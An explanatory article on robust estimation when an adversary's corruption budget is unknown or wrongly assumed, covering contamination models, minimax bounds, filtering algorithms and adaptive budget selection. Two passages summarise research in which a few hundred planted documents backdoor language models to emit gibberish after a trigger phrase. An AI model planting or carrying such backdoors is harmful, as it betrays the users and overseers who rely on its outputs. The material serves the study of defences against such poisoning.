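# Robust learning when the adversary's budget is unknown or wrongly assumed

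## What an adversarial budget is and how it can be wrong

Robust learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with data or inputs that someone may have tampered with. Most of its methods have to be given a limit on the tampering in advance. Suppose a team averages 10,000 readings from a network of temperature sensors and suspects that some are false. An ordinary average offers no protection, because one reading that is wrong by a million degrees moves it by a hundred. A common remedy is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. But the team has to choose how many to discard. If it chooses 5% at each end, it drops 500 readings from the top and 500 from the bottom and keeps 9,000. That works as long as no more than 500 readings are false, because any false reading that survives then lies within the range of the honest ones.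 If 800 readings are false and each is a thousand degrees too high, 300 of them survive and the answer comes out about 33 degrees too high.

An adversarial budget is the limit on what the adversary may change. The true budget is what the adversary can or does use. The assumed budget, written β, is the value the designer built the method for, here 5%. The two often differ because tight bounds on the corrupted fraction are not available in practice (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022, *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*).

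A wrong or missing budget can make the answer inaccurate, as in the 33 degrees above. It can also make the stated uncertainty wrong, in this case the "plus or minus half a degree" that the team prints beside its average. Finally, it can lead the team to choose the wrong defence, such as buying trimming software when it needed locks on the sensor cabinets.

### Four units

Researchers measure budgets in four units, and the unit usually depends on where the attack falls.

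The temperature team used a contamination share, ε, which is the fraction of the training data (whatever the method learns from) that the adversary controls. Theorists work mainly with Huber contamination, in which each data point comes from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε, and with strong contamination, in which the adversary inspects the clean sample before replacing a fraction ε of it. Tampering with training data is called poisoning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe an early case in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages.

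A budget can also be an absolute number, such as the poison count, m, which is the number of training examples the adversary controls. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text of language models. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Poisoning that acts only when a trigger is present is called a backdoor. The adversary needs access twice, first to plant the examples during training and then to put the trigger into an input once the model is in use.

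For attacks on inputs at use, the budget is often given as an attack radius, r, which is the largest distance by which the adversary may move a single input. For images, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example of a rule that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. Spoofing, which means feeding false signals to a sensor, is also an attack on inputs at use. For example, a transmitter can imitate navigation satellites. A distance often describes spoofing poorly because a spoofed sensor can report anything, so the designer may do better to ask how many sensors can give false readings.

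For systems that learn while they work, the budget is the total corruption, C, which is the sum of the sizes of the adversary's changes over all rounds. Suppose a website picks an advert for each visitor and learns from the clicks, scoring a click as 1 and no click as 0. If a rival falsifies 200 of these scores, C is 200, whether the rival does it in one afternoon or over a year. The tampered record of clicks is both the system's training data and its daily input.

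### The worst case as a game

Ordinary testing is a weak guide to how a system will fare against an adversary, who looks for failures on purpose instead of drawing inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

Theorists therefore treat the problem as a game with two moves. The designer picks a method. The adversary, who knows the method, picks the worst attack that the budget permits. The assumption that the adversary knows the method comes from cryptography, where it bears the name of Kerckhoffs' principle, and Carlini and colleagues hold that a designer cannot reasonably count on keeping a defence algorithm secret. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee in this game, over all allowed truths and attacks:

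$$R^{*}(\varepsilon)\;=\;\min_{M}\;\max_{\theta,\;A\in\mathcal{A}(\varepsilon)}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(M(A(X)),\,\theta\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the truth (the real temperature), X is the honest data, A is an attack that alters the data, and 𝒜(ε) is the set of all attacks that stay within the share ε. M is the designer's method, and the expectation averages over the random variation in the readings. For each method, one finds the truth and the attack that make its expected error largest, then chooses the method whose worst-case error is smallest. The same formula works for the other units, with m, r or C in place of ε. A larger budget only adds attacks to the set, so the minimax risk cannot fall as the budget grows.

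The budget in this formula is a rule of the game that the designer cannot set. If the designer solves the game for a budget of β but the adversary's budget is a larger ε, the solution is correct for budget β but not necessarily for the game being played.

### Four ways to be wrong

If the budget is set too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Jain and colleagues note that when β is below the true share, the error of a typical method can be arbitrarily large. *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (Zhang and Singer, 2026) includes an experiment that shows how the error arises. They generated 600 points in ten dimensions and made 10% of them outliers, centred eight units from the true mean. Their method gives each point a weight of at most 1/((1−β)N), where N is the number of points, so the weights must cover at least a share 1−β of the data. With β = 0.05, they must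 cover at least 95% of the points, but only 90% of the points are not outliers. Even the best weighting then leaves 1 − 0.90/0.95, or 5.3%, of the weight on outliers. Multiplying 5.3% by eight units gives 0.42, the average error they measured. With the correct β = 0.10, the error dropped to 0.086.

Setting the budget β too high weakens a method's accuracy guarantee, because the guaranteed error grows with β whatever the true share of contaminated data. For the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, Jain and colleagues cite a guarantee proportional to β√log(1/β). Assuming 20% when the truth is 1% therefore gives a guarantee about twelve times weaker than necessary. The budget also has an upper limit, because every method has a breakdown point, a contamination share above which its error can be made arbitrarily large. For the problems that Jain and colleagues consider, this point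 is below one half. The actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller than the loss in the guarantee. In Zhang and Singer's experiment, assuming 12% to 20% instead of the correct 10% left the error between 0.086 and 0.089. But their outliers were well separated from the honest points, and they warn that overestimating the budget may do more harm in harder cases.

Counting in the wrong unit is harder to notice, because the number itself may look sensible. Earlier work on poisoning the initial training of language models assumed that the adversary controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, 0.1% would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length they used, but their attack needed only 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text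 and 0.00016% of the largest model's, and the attack worked on both. A defender who tested the smallest model might see that 0.0035% is enough to do harm and screen all later training sets until poison makes up at most 0.001%. On the largest model's text, that standard would let through about 1,500 documents, about six times what the attack needs.

The last error is to describe the wrong kind of change. If the adversary raises every sensor reading by half a degree instead of producing wild readings, the trimmed mean also rises by half a degree, whatever the value of β. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) formalizes this by defining a threat model as a function that measures how threatening a change is, together with a threshold on that function. A designer can set the right threshold on the wrong function. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen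 Attacks* (2022) compares sets of changes instead. The adversary is foreseen if every change it can make is in the set the designer trained for, and unforeseen if its set contains all of the designer's set and more. An adversary that makes different changes, rather than just additional ones, fits neither definition, though the sensor example suggests that such adversaries matter.

Researchers dispute how much this undermines work on small attack radii. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports no real-world example in which an attacker needed changes too small for a person to see, and concludes that more robustness has no clear relationship to security unless the defender is certain what limits the attacker. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats badly but defend them, arguing that a model which fails against small changes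 will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Both can be right, because failure within a narrow budget is a bad sign even if success is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who ignores that budget. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords), in which the attackers mostly cropped, masked or blurred images and did not use optimised perturbations.

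A defence can therefore satisfy its stated claim and still be of little use. If a designer claims robustness to changes of at most 1.5 in Euclidean distance, Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack that uses another distance measure as breaking the defence, however instructive the attack is.

### Unknown budgets and mis-stated ones

A budget is unknown when the designer has no figure for it and admits this, and mis-stated when the designer enters a wrong figure. A mis-stated budget is more dangerous because the software prints the same guarantee whether the figure is right or wrong, so the output may not show that the guarantee is void.

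A designer who doesn't know the budget can look for an adaptive method, whose guarantee holds for every budget in a range without the designer having to specify one. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, constructed adaptive estimators for several standard problems. Jain and colleagues later gave a general recipe that runs an existing method at many values of β and picks among the results, which increases the guaranteed error by roughly a factor of three. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, judges that knowing the share usually matters little for estimates, with exceptions such as problems where the spread of the honest data is also unknown. Knowing the share can matter more for the interval around an estimate. According to *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*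 (2025), Luo and Gao studied such intervals in 2024 for a simple case, the centre of a Gaussian distribution, and found that the best adaptive guarantee is considerably weaker than the best guarantee with a known budget.

Estimating the share of false readings from the data requires extra assumptions. Suppose 9,500 readings cluster near 20 degrees and 500 near 25. Perhaps 5% of the readings are false, or perhaps none are and the building has a warm corner. *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (2017) states that one can rewrite a mixture of honest and false data with one contamination share as a mixture with another share, and the data look the same under both descriptions. The method in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) recovers the share well when the outliers lie mostly where the model of the honest data puts little probability. Faulty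 sensors may well produce such outliers, but an adversary who wants to stay hidden has good reason to put false readings where honest ones are common.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and they differ in how far they reach.

A mathematical proof covers every attack in its model, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but its guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. Kamath's statement about the median, for example, holds for Gaussian data with known variance and a contamination share below one third, and it leaves the constants unspecified. If the real data don't fit the assumptions, or the adversary does something the model doesn't permit, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply.

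A certificate is a proof that no attack within the stated budget changes a particular trained model's prediction on a particular input. It is more concrete than a minimax theorem but much narrower. Vassilev and colleagues note that randomized smoothing, a widely used way to obtain certificates, typically certifies only some of the test inputs.

Experiments test robustness only against the attacks that the experimenters tried. In principle, one could define a classifier's robustness as its average loss when the adversary makes the worst allowed change to every input. Carlini and colleagues explain that computing this exactly is usually intractable, so experimenters use the best attack they can find instead. A successful attack shows that its budget was enough, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was not clever enough. For example, Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that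 circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each. The same caution applies to the language models above. Souly and colleagues saw no success with 100 documents, but 100 might still be enough for a different backdoor.

Unlike the other kinds of evidence, field records show what real adversaries did, but only where somebody noticed. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later got past the same service with fake driving licences and a collection of wigs, as part of a 2.5 million dollar fraud. His case is on record because investigators caught him, so such counts are best read as a lower limit on what attackers do.

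## Proofs for a known budget: the best achievable worst-case error

To measure how much an unknown budget worsens the error, we need to know how well a designer can do when the budget is known and correct. Theorists have a nearly complete answer for the most studied problem, estimating an average. Even when the designer knows the correct budget, some error remains no matter how much data is available.

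### Two adversaries

Peter Huber introduced his contamination model in 1964. Suppose the honest temperature readings follow a normal distribution N(θ,1), centred on the true temperature θ with a standard deviation of one degree. If Q is the distribution that the adversary chooses, each reading X follows the mixture

$$X\;\sim\;(1-\varepsilon)\,N(\theta,1)+\varepsilon\,Q$$

Huber's adversary chooses Q, the distribution of the false readings, without seeing which honest readings were drawn. Q may put all its probability on a million degrees, or it may be the honest distribution shifted by a tenth of a degree. The adversary can add false readings but cannot remove honest ones.

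Strong contamination lifts both restrictions, so the adversary can also delete honest readings of its choice. Kamath points out that this model covers a case with no attacker, in which the data come from a distribution within total variation distance ε of the one the designer assumed. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

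### The mean and the median

Under Huber's model, the expected reading is (1−ε)θ plus ε times the mean of Q. The mean of Q can be anything, so Loh concludes in lecture notes that contamination can bias the sample average without limit, however small ε is. Under strong contamination, overwriting a single reading is enough to move the average arbitrarily far.

The median depends only on the order of the readings. A reading of a million degrees counts as one reading above the middle, and so does a reading of 21. The most that Huber's adversary can do is to put all its readings on one side, say far above. The median is then the point x with half of the total probability below it, and everything below it is honest:

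$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(x-\theta)=\tfrac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x-\theta=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. No other Q moves the median further, because any false reading below x pulls it back. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, give the same formula. They cite Huber's result that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of all estimators that shift by the same constant when a constant is added to every reading.

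A strong adversary takes a share ε of the readings from below the middle and sends them far above it. The same reasoning then gives a bias of Φ⁻¹(½+ε), about twice as large when ε is small. In degrees:

| Contamination share ε | Median's worst bias, Huber | Median's worst bias, strong | Sampling error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.126 | 0.0125 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.253 | 0.0125 |

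The last column is the median's standard error on honest data, about 1.25/√n. At 1% Huber contamination, the bias and the sampling error are about equal, and at 10% the bias is eleven times the sampling error. With a hundred times as many sensors, the sampling error falls to 0.00125 but the bias does not change.

For small ε, Huber's bias is about 1.25ε, so it overtakes the sampling error once ε passes 1/√n. That threshold is 100 false readings in 10,000, or 1,000 in a million. As the dataset grows, the number of false readings needed to reach the threshold rises but their share of the data falls, so a team with a lot of data has to worry about levels of contamination that a team with little data could ignore.

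*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) bounds the bias and sampling error together. With probability at least 95%, the median lies within √(2.1π)·(1.36/√n + ε) of the truth, provided 1/√n + ε is small. With 10,000 readings and ε = 5%, this bound is 0.16 degrees. The team needs to know ε to compute the bound, though not to compute the median.

### Why no method does better

Perhaps a cleverer method could remove the bias. A short argument rules this out.

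Suppose the budget is 5% and the true temperature is either 20.00 or 20.13. If it is 20.00, the adversary adds false readings above the midpoint, where honest readings would be more common if the temperature were 20.13. If it is 20.13, the adversary adds false readings below the midpoint. The adversary can choose the amounts so that the two contaminated distributions are identical. Any method then gives the same answers in both cases, and every answer is at least about 0.066 away from one of the two temperatures. More readings would not help, because they would have the same distribution in both cases.

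How far apart can the two temperatures be before the trick fails? The adversary has to fill in the region where one honest curve rises above the other. The area of that region is (1−ε) times the total variation distance between the honest distributions, and the adversary has ε to spend. The trick therefore works as long as the distance is at most ε/(1−ε). For two normal curves whose centres lie δ apart, the distance is 2Φ(δ/2)−1. Setting this equal to ε/(1−ε) and solving gives

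$$\frac{\delta}{2}=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

which is exactly the median's worst-case bias. With unlimited data, then, the median is as good as any method can be. With limited data, the usual sampling error comes on top, and the minimax error is of order 1/√n + ε. "Of order" means up to a constant factor, and most of the results below are statements of this kind.

The ε in this rate depends on the honest data being Gaussian. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) collects lower bounds on the error under weaker assumptions. If we assume only that the honest distribution's tails are at least as light as a Gaussian's, the bound is of order ε√log(1/ε). If we assume only that its variance is finite, the bound is of order √ε. For ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.01 for Gaussian data, 0.02 for light tails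 and 0.1 for finite variance.

An example shows where √ε comes from. In one building, the honest sensors all read exactly 20 degrees, while in a second building 1% of them read 30 because they sit beside a boiler and the rest read 20. The true averages are 20 and 20.1, and the standard deviation in the second building is about one degree. An adversary with a budget of 1% can make that share of the sensors in the first building read 30, so that the data from the two buildings look the same. A team that wrongly assumes its readings are Gaussian can therefore overstate its accuracy about tenfold, even if it has the budget right.

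### Many dimensions

Each data point can also be a list of d numbers, such as 100 measurements from one weather station, with the error measured as straight-line distance. For Gaussian data with known spread, the minimax error is then of order √(d/n) + ε. Only the sampling term, √(d/n), grows with the dimension.

The obvious method, taking the median of each of the 100 coordinates separately, does not achieve this rate. The adversary can invent stations that report very high values in every coordinate. At ε = 5%, each median is then off by 0.066, and the total error is √100 times as large, or 0.66.

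John Tukey's generalisation of the median does better. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Adrover and Ruiz cite its worst-case bias in two or more dimensions as Φ⁻¹((1+ε)/(2(1−ε))). When ε is 5%, this is 0.13, regardless of the number of dimensions. The floor of 0.066 still applies, because the argument about two temperatures works along any line, so the Tukey median's worst-case bias is at most about twice the best possible.

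*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) proved the rate for the Tukey median and a matching lower bound. The rate therefore stays the same with on the order of √(nd) outliers. With 10,000 stations and 100 measurements each, that is on the order of 1,000 false stations, compared with 100 if each station took only one measurement.

The rate does not show how quickly the error grows at high contamination. Adrover and Ruiz report that the Tukey median's bias rises from 2.5ε at 1% contamination to 4.9ε at 30%. At one third, the bias is infinite. Computing the Tukey median is also NP-hard, which makes it unusable in practice beyond a few dimensions.

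### How filtering finds the outliers

According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew with the dimension. Two groups then found fast algorithms that largely avoid both problems. The central idea is to look for outliers by direction, because a point's distance from the centre can be misleading.

In 100 dimensions, an honest Gaussian point typically lies about √100 = 10 units from the centre. Suppose the adversary controls 5% of the points and places them all 10 units out in the same direction. None looks unusual by its distance, but together they shift the mean by 0.5. They can be detected from the variance along that direction, which rises from 1 to about 5.7. More generally, to move the mean by Δ, a share ε of false points must lie about Δ/ε away on average, which adds roughly Δ²/ε to the variance in that direction.

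A typical filter uses this as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
2. Find the direction in which their variance is largest, and call that variance λ.
3. If λ is at most 1 + c·ε·log(1/ε), where c is a constant from the proof, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise project all points onto that direction. Find a cut-off beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian tail allows, delete the points beyond it, and go back to step 1.

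Each deletion removes some honest points but more false ones. Losing those honest points does little harm, because in a large enough Gaussian sample, every subset that keeps a share 1−ε of the points has nearly the right mean, and nearly the right variance in every direction.

The budget enters at step 3, in the limit on the variance. This limit cannot be exactly 1, because removing a few extreme honest points changes the variance by order ε·log(1/ε). With c = 1 and ε = 5%, for example, the filter stops once the largest variance is at most 1.15. An adversary who places its points two units out in one direction produces a variance of 1.14, passes the test and moves the mean by 0.10. If the team had assumed 20%, the limit would be 1.32, and the same adversary, still with only 5% of the points, could go out to 2.8 units and move the mean by 0.14. If the team had assumed 1%, the limit would be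 1.05, and the variance might exceed it with no surplus of points in the tail for the filter to delete, a case the theorem no longer covers.

When the budget is correct, the error is of order √(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε). At ε = 5%, the extra factor √log(1/ε) is about 1.7, and Kamath cites evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid it. The filter also requires the variance of the honest data to be known, because otherwise excess variance can't be identified. There are versions for Gaussian data with unknown covariance, but they must also examine fourth moments (averages of fourth powers).

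### Close to one half

The median's worst-case bias under Huber's model becomes infinite at ε = ½, the median's breakdown point, but is 0.97 at ε = 0.40 and still only 2.06 at ε = 0.49. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) bounds the median's error in this range by a multiple of √log(e/(1−2ε)), which grows very slowly until ε is very close to ½.

Until recently, most minimax results required ε to stay a fixed distance below one half. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, closed the gap for strong contamination. With honest variance 1 in each coordinate and no prior restriction on the mean, they find that the minimax squared error is of the order of the larger of two terms:

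$$\frac{d}{n(1-2\varepsilon)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon^{2}\log\frac{e}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The left-hand term is an ordinary sampling error with n replaced by n(1−2ε). If k points are false, the adversary can use them to cancel the evidence from k honest ones, leaving n−2k informative points. Peng and Neykov prove that the best achievable worst-case squared error is at least half that of a clean problem with n−2k points. If 4,900 of 10,000 points are false, the team effectively has 200.

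In high dimensions, this loss of data can add more error than the bias does. For d = 1,000 and the same 4,900 false points, the sampling term rises from 0.1 to 5, while the contamination term is about 1.2. In one dimension, the sampling term is only 0.005, so contamination dominates.

The minimax risk allows the method to depend on the number of false points, so it is a benchmark for a designer who knows that number. When more than half of the points are false, no method can recover the mean, because two different means can produce the same corrupted data. Researchers then aim for a list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth.

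### When every point moves a little

In *Wasserstein contamination*, the adversary may change every point slightly, whereas in the previous two models it changes a few points arbitrarily. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of tissue images from several hospitals, where differences in imaging technique change every image slightly without creating outliers. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. The budget, w, is the root-mean-square distance by which the adversary may move the training points. An attack radius, which limits changes to the inputs a trained model receives in use, needs different proofs.

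The sample mean works well here, although it fails under Huber's model. Moving the points by w on average moves their mean by at most w. No method can guarantee a smaller error than w. If the true mean is 20 and the adversary raises every reading by w, the data look the same as if the true mean were 20 + 2w and the adversary had lowered every reading by w, so any estimate is off by at least w in one of the two cases. The best achievable worst-case error is therefore of order 1/√n + w, where w replaces the ε in the rate for Huber's model.

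Chao and Dobriban prove the sharper result that, for normal data and squared error, the sample mean is exactly minimax for every w. Least squares has the same property for prediction error in linear regression. A designer facing this kind of adversary loses no accuracy by not knowing w, because the same method is best for every w.

The median, however, is a poor choice against this adversary. Suppose w is 0.01 degrees and the true temperature is 20. The adversary raises only the readings between 20.00 and 20.09, about 3.6% of the total, to 20.09. The root-mean-square change over all readings is 0.01, so the attack is within budget. The median is now 20.09, while no attack within this budget could have moved the mean by more than 0.01. The median is fragile here because many honest readings lie close to the middle, so the adversary can shift it by changing each of them only slightly.

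So for a simple average of Gaussian readings, the team needs to know the budget's shape, but not its size, before it can choose a method.

### Sources with different known rates

Sensors are rarely all equally exposed. Some sit in locked cabinets and some on lamp posts. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, extend Huber's model to this case by giving each data point i its own known probability of corruption, λᵢ. For a Gaussian mean in one dimension, and for bounded data in any dimension, they establish the minimax rate. For the Gaussian mean the squared error is of order

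$$\min_{t}\left(\frac{1}{\#\{i:\lambda_i\le t\}}+t^{2}\right)$$

The designer picks a threshold t, discards every point with a corruption rate above t, and treats the rest as if they all had rate t. A higher threshold keeps more data but also admits more contamination.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 sensors are in cabinets, with a corruption rate of 1%, and the other 9,000 are on lamp posts, with a rate of 10%. The cabinet sensors alone give 1/1,000 + 0.01² = 0.0011. All the sensors together give 1/10,000 + 0.1² = 0.0101, which is about nine times worse, so the team should ignore the lamp-post data even though it is nine tenths of the total.

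Giving the lamp posts no weight loses little, and the proof of the lower bound for bounded data explains why. Suppose honest readings are +1 or −1, with a true average of either −0.1 or +0.1. An adversary who controls at least 9.1% of a source's readings can make +1 and −1 equally likely in both cases. That source then carries no information about which average is true, so only cleaner sources can distinguish the two.

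For Gaussian data with d coordinates, the best guarantee that Chaudhuri and colleagues prove replaces the 1 in the fraction with d, which can reverse the advice. With 100 measurements per sensor, the cabinets alone give 100/1,000 + 0.01², or about 0.1, and all sensors together give 100/10,000 + 0.1² = 0.02. Sampling error is now the larger problem, so the lamp posts are worth keeping. But the guarantee may not be the best possible, because the proven lower bound is smaller by a factor of √d, here 10, and Chaudhuri and colleagues leave that gap open. They suspect that weighting points by their reliability, instead of using a sharp cut-off, might narrow it.

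The designer does not need exact rates either. The upper bounds still hold, up to a constant, if the designer's estimate for each source is no more than a constant factor below the true rate, and past performance may often provide such an estimate. The guarantee fails if a supposedly safe cabinet has a rate far above its stated 1%, just as it does when a single overall budget is too low.

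## Proofs for an unknown budget: estimates lose little accuracy

A team can compute the median without knowing the budget, since the calculation is the same whether 1% or 30% of its sensors are false. On Gaussian readings, the guarantee that Kamath cites for the median has the minimax rate, so the best adaptive guarantee is at most a constant factor worse than the best guarantee with the budget known. With unlimited data under Huber's model, the two guarantees are equal because no method beats the median.

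Most robust methods, such as the trimmed mean and filtering, need a budget as an input. Jain and colleagues handle these by running the method at many values of β and then choosing among the results.

### Comparing the runs

Suppose a method has an error guarantee f(β) that grows with β. Its estimate θ̂(β) lies within f(β) of the truth θ if β is at least the true share ε, and can be anything if β is smaller. The run with β equal to ε has the best guarantee, but the designer doesn't know which run that is.

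The runs can be checked against each other. If two of them both satisfy their guarantees, their estimates are at most f(β) + f(β′) apart, because each lies within its own distance of θ. A larger gap proves that the smaller of the two budgets is too small. The designer therefore keeps the smallest β that satisfies

$$|\hat\theta(\beta)-\hat\theta(\beta')|\;\le\; f(\beta)+f(\beta')\qquad\text{for every larger }\beta'\text{ on the list.}$$

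Call this value β̂. If ε is on the list, the error of the chosen estimate is at most 3f(ε). The proof uses the triangle inequality:

1. The run at ε passes the test, because it and all runs with larger budgets satisfy their guarantees. So β̂ is at most ε.
2. The chosen run also passed the test, so its estimate is within f(β̂) + f(ε) of the estimate at ε.
3. The estimate at ε is within f(ε) of θ.

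Adding the distances gives f(β̂) + 2f(ε), and f(β̂) is at most f(ε). The argument doesn't depend on how the method works or what the false readings look like. It also holds for estimates with many coordinates or estimates of whole distributions, as long as a distance between them is defined.

Since ε can be any number, Jain and colleagues use a geometric grid. The first β is the largest share the method can tolerate, and each later β is the previous one divided by a fixed ratio, until f(β) is negligible. With a ratio of 1.1, some β on the grid lies between ε and 1.1ε, and the bound becomes 3f(1.1ε). Going from 40% to below 0.1% takes 64 runs with this ratio, or ten if β is halved each time.

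If each guarantee holds only with high probability, all the runs that the proof relies on must succeed. If ten runs each fail with probability 0.1%, the probability that at least one fails is at most 1%.

For a high-dimensional Gaussian mean, assuming 20% corruption when the truth is 1% weakens the guarantee by a factor of about 12. The selection rule with a ratio of 1.1 weakens it by a factor of about 3.3, which is about the same as assuming 4%. In this example, the rule therefore improves the guarantee only if the designer's safe upper limit is more than about four times the true share.

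### A worked example

A cold store has a true temperature of 0 degrees, and 10% of its sensors are false. The team uses a method with f(β) = 2β and gets these results:

| Assumed budget β | Guaranteed error f(β) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The first three estimates are within their guarantees. The last has no valid guarantee, because 5% is below the true share.

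The team tests 0.05 first. Its estimate differs by 0.95 degrees from the estimate at 0.10, but the rule allows only 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so 0.05 fails. The team then tests 0.10. Its estimate differs by 0.07 degrees from the one at 0.20, where the rule allows 0.60, and by 0.15 degrees from the one at 0.40, where the rule allows 1.00. Since 0.10 passes both comparisons, the team uses its estimate, which is 0.15 degrees.

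Suppose the last estimate had been 0.40 instead of 1.10. It would differ from the estimate at 0.10 by 0.25, within the permitted 0.30, and would also pass the other two comparisons. The rule would pick 0.05, half the true share, and return 0.40 degrees. The error would still be below 3f(0.10) = 0.6, as the proof guarantees.

The selected β is therefore not an estimate of the true share. It would be a mistake to report that "5% of the sensors are false", or to give f(0.05) = 0.10 as the margin of error when the actual error is 0.40. *Robust Inference via Multiplier Bootstrap* (2019) makes a similar point about a related procedure, whose estimate is near-optimal even though the parameter it selects may not be theoretically optimal.

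### From a factor of three to two

Jain and colleagues also give a version with a factor of two. It places an interval of half-width f(β) around each estimate, finds the smallest β for which the intervals at β and all larger budgets have a point in common, and returns any such point. The true value lies in every interval for budgets of ε or more, so the selected β is again at most ε. The returned point and the true value therefore both lie in the interval at ε, and are at most 2f(ε) apart. In the second version of the cold-store example, the four intervals overlap between 0.30 and 0.35, so the error is at most 0.35.

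In many dimensions the intervals become balls, and finding a point in all of them can be computationally hard. The factor-three rule avoids this problem because it uses only the distances between pairs of estimates.

No rule that uses only the estimates and their guarantees can achieve a factor below two. Suppose a cautious run returns 20 degrees with a guarantee of 1 degree, and a bold run returns 21.01 with a guarantee of 0.01. If the truth is 21, both guarantees hold, and a rule with factor c must answer within 0.01c of 21. If the truth is 19, only the cautious guarantee holds, and the rule must answer within c of 19. The same answer must meet both conditions, and 19 and 21 are two degrees apart, so 1.01c must be at least 2, which makes c at least 1.98. Shrinking the bold guarantee brings this lower bound arbitrarily close to 2. A method that also uses the readings can avoid this limit,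 as the median does.

### Lepski's method

The idea of comparing cautious and bold settings comes from Lepski's method, which was developed in the early 1990s for problems without adversaries. *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* describes its classical use. Suppose a statistician wants to know how common readings near 20 degrees are, and counts the readings in a window around 20. A wide window blurs the density curve, while a narrow one gives a noisy estimate because it contains few readings. The best width depends on the curve's smoothness, which is unknown. Lepski's method keeps the widest window whose estimate agrees, up to random error, with the estimates from all narrower windows.

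A narrow window corresponds to a large β, since both are safe but imprecise. Statisticians had applied the method to unknown numbers of outliers before Jain and colleagues did. *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (2019) describes the version with intersecting balls, then replaces it with pairwise checks because the intersection is awkward to compute. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) searches a geometric grid of outlier fractions from about 28% down to the order of √(d/n), below which sampling error dominates. Its risk bound also grows by a factor of three, so the estimator loses asymptotic efficiency, meaning that it no longer matches the best possible accuracy, constants included, as the sample grows. Jain and colleagues contributed a version that treats the underlying algorithm as a black box, so one proof covers all such algorithms.

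*Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020) offers an alternative to comparing estimates. It divides the data into k groups and has to choose k without knowing the number of outliers. It uses the smallest power of two at which the harmonic mean of the groups' standard deviations agrees with a preliminary estimate of the honest data's spread. A group with an extreme outlier has a huge standard deviation, so it adds almost nothing to the sum of reciprocals used to compute the harmonic mean. If 10 of 100 groups are affected, the harmonic mean is only about 11% too high. If there were only ten groups and all were affected, it would be far too high, and the method would try a larger k.

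### What the designer still has to know

The selection rule requires f, including its constants, instead of ε. Many theorems give f only up to an unspecified constant, which is not enough to run the rule.

The error guarantee weakens if the designer chooses an f that is too large. If the team in the cold store uses 10β instead of 2β, the permitted gap between the runs at 0.05 and 0.10 is 1.50, so the estimate of 1.10 degrees passes and becomes the answer. If the designer's function is k times the correct f, the same triangle inequality gives a bound of (2k+1)f(ε), where f is the correct function. Here k is 5, so the bound is eleven times f(0.10) instead of three times.

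If the team uses 0.1β, which is too small, the correct run at 0.10 fails against the run at 0.20, and the run at 0.20 fails against the run at 0.40. The rule then falls back on the largest budget and returns 0.30 degrees. In general, a function that is too small can lose the whole benefit of adapting, but the error stays below the larger of 3f(ε) and the true guarantee at the largest β. Choosing a function that is too large or too small does less damage than assuming a budget below the true share.

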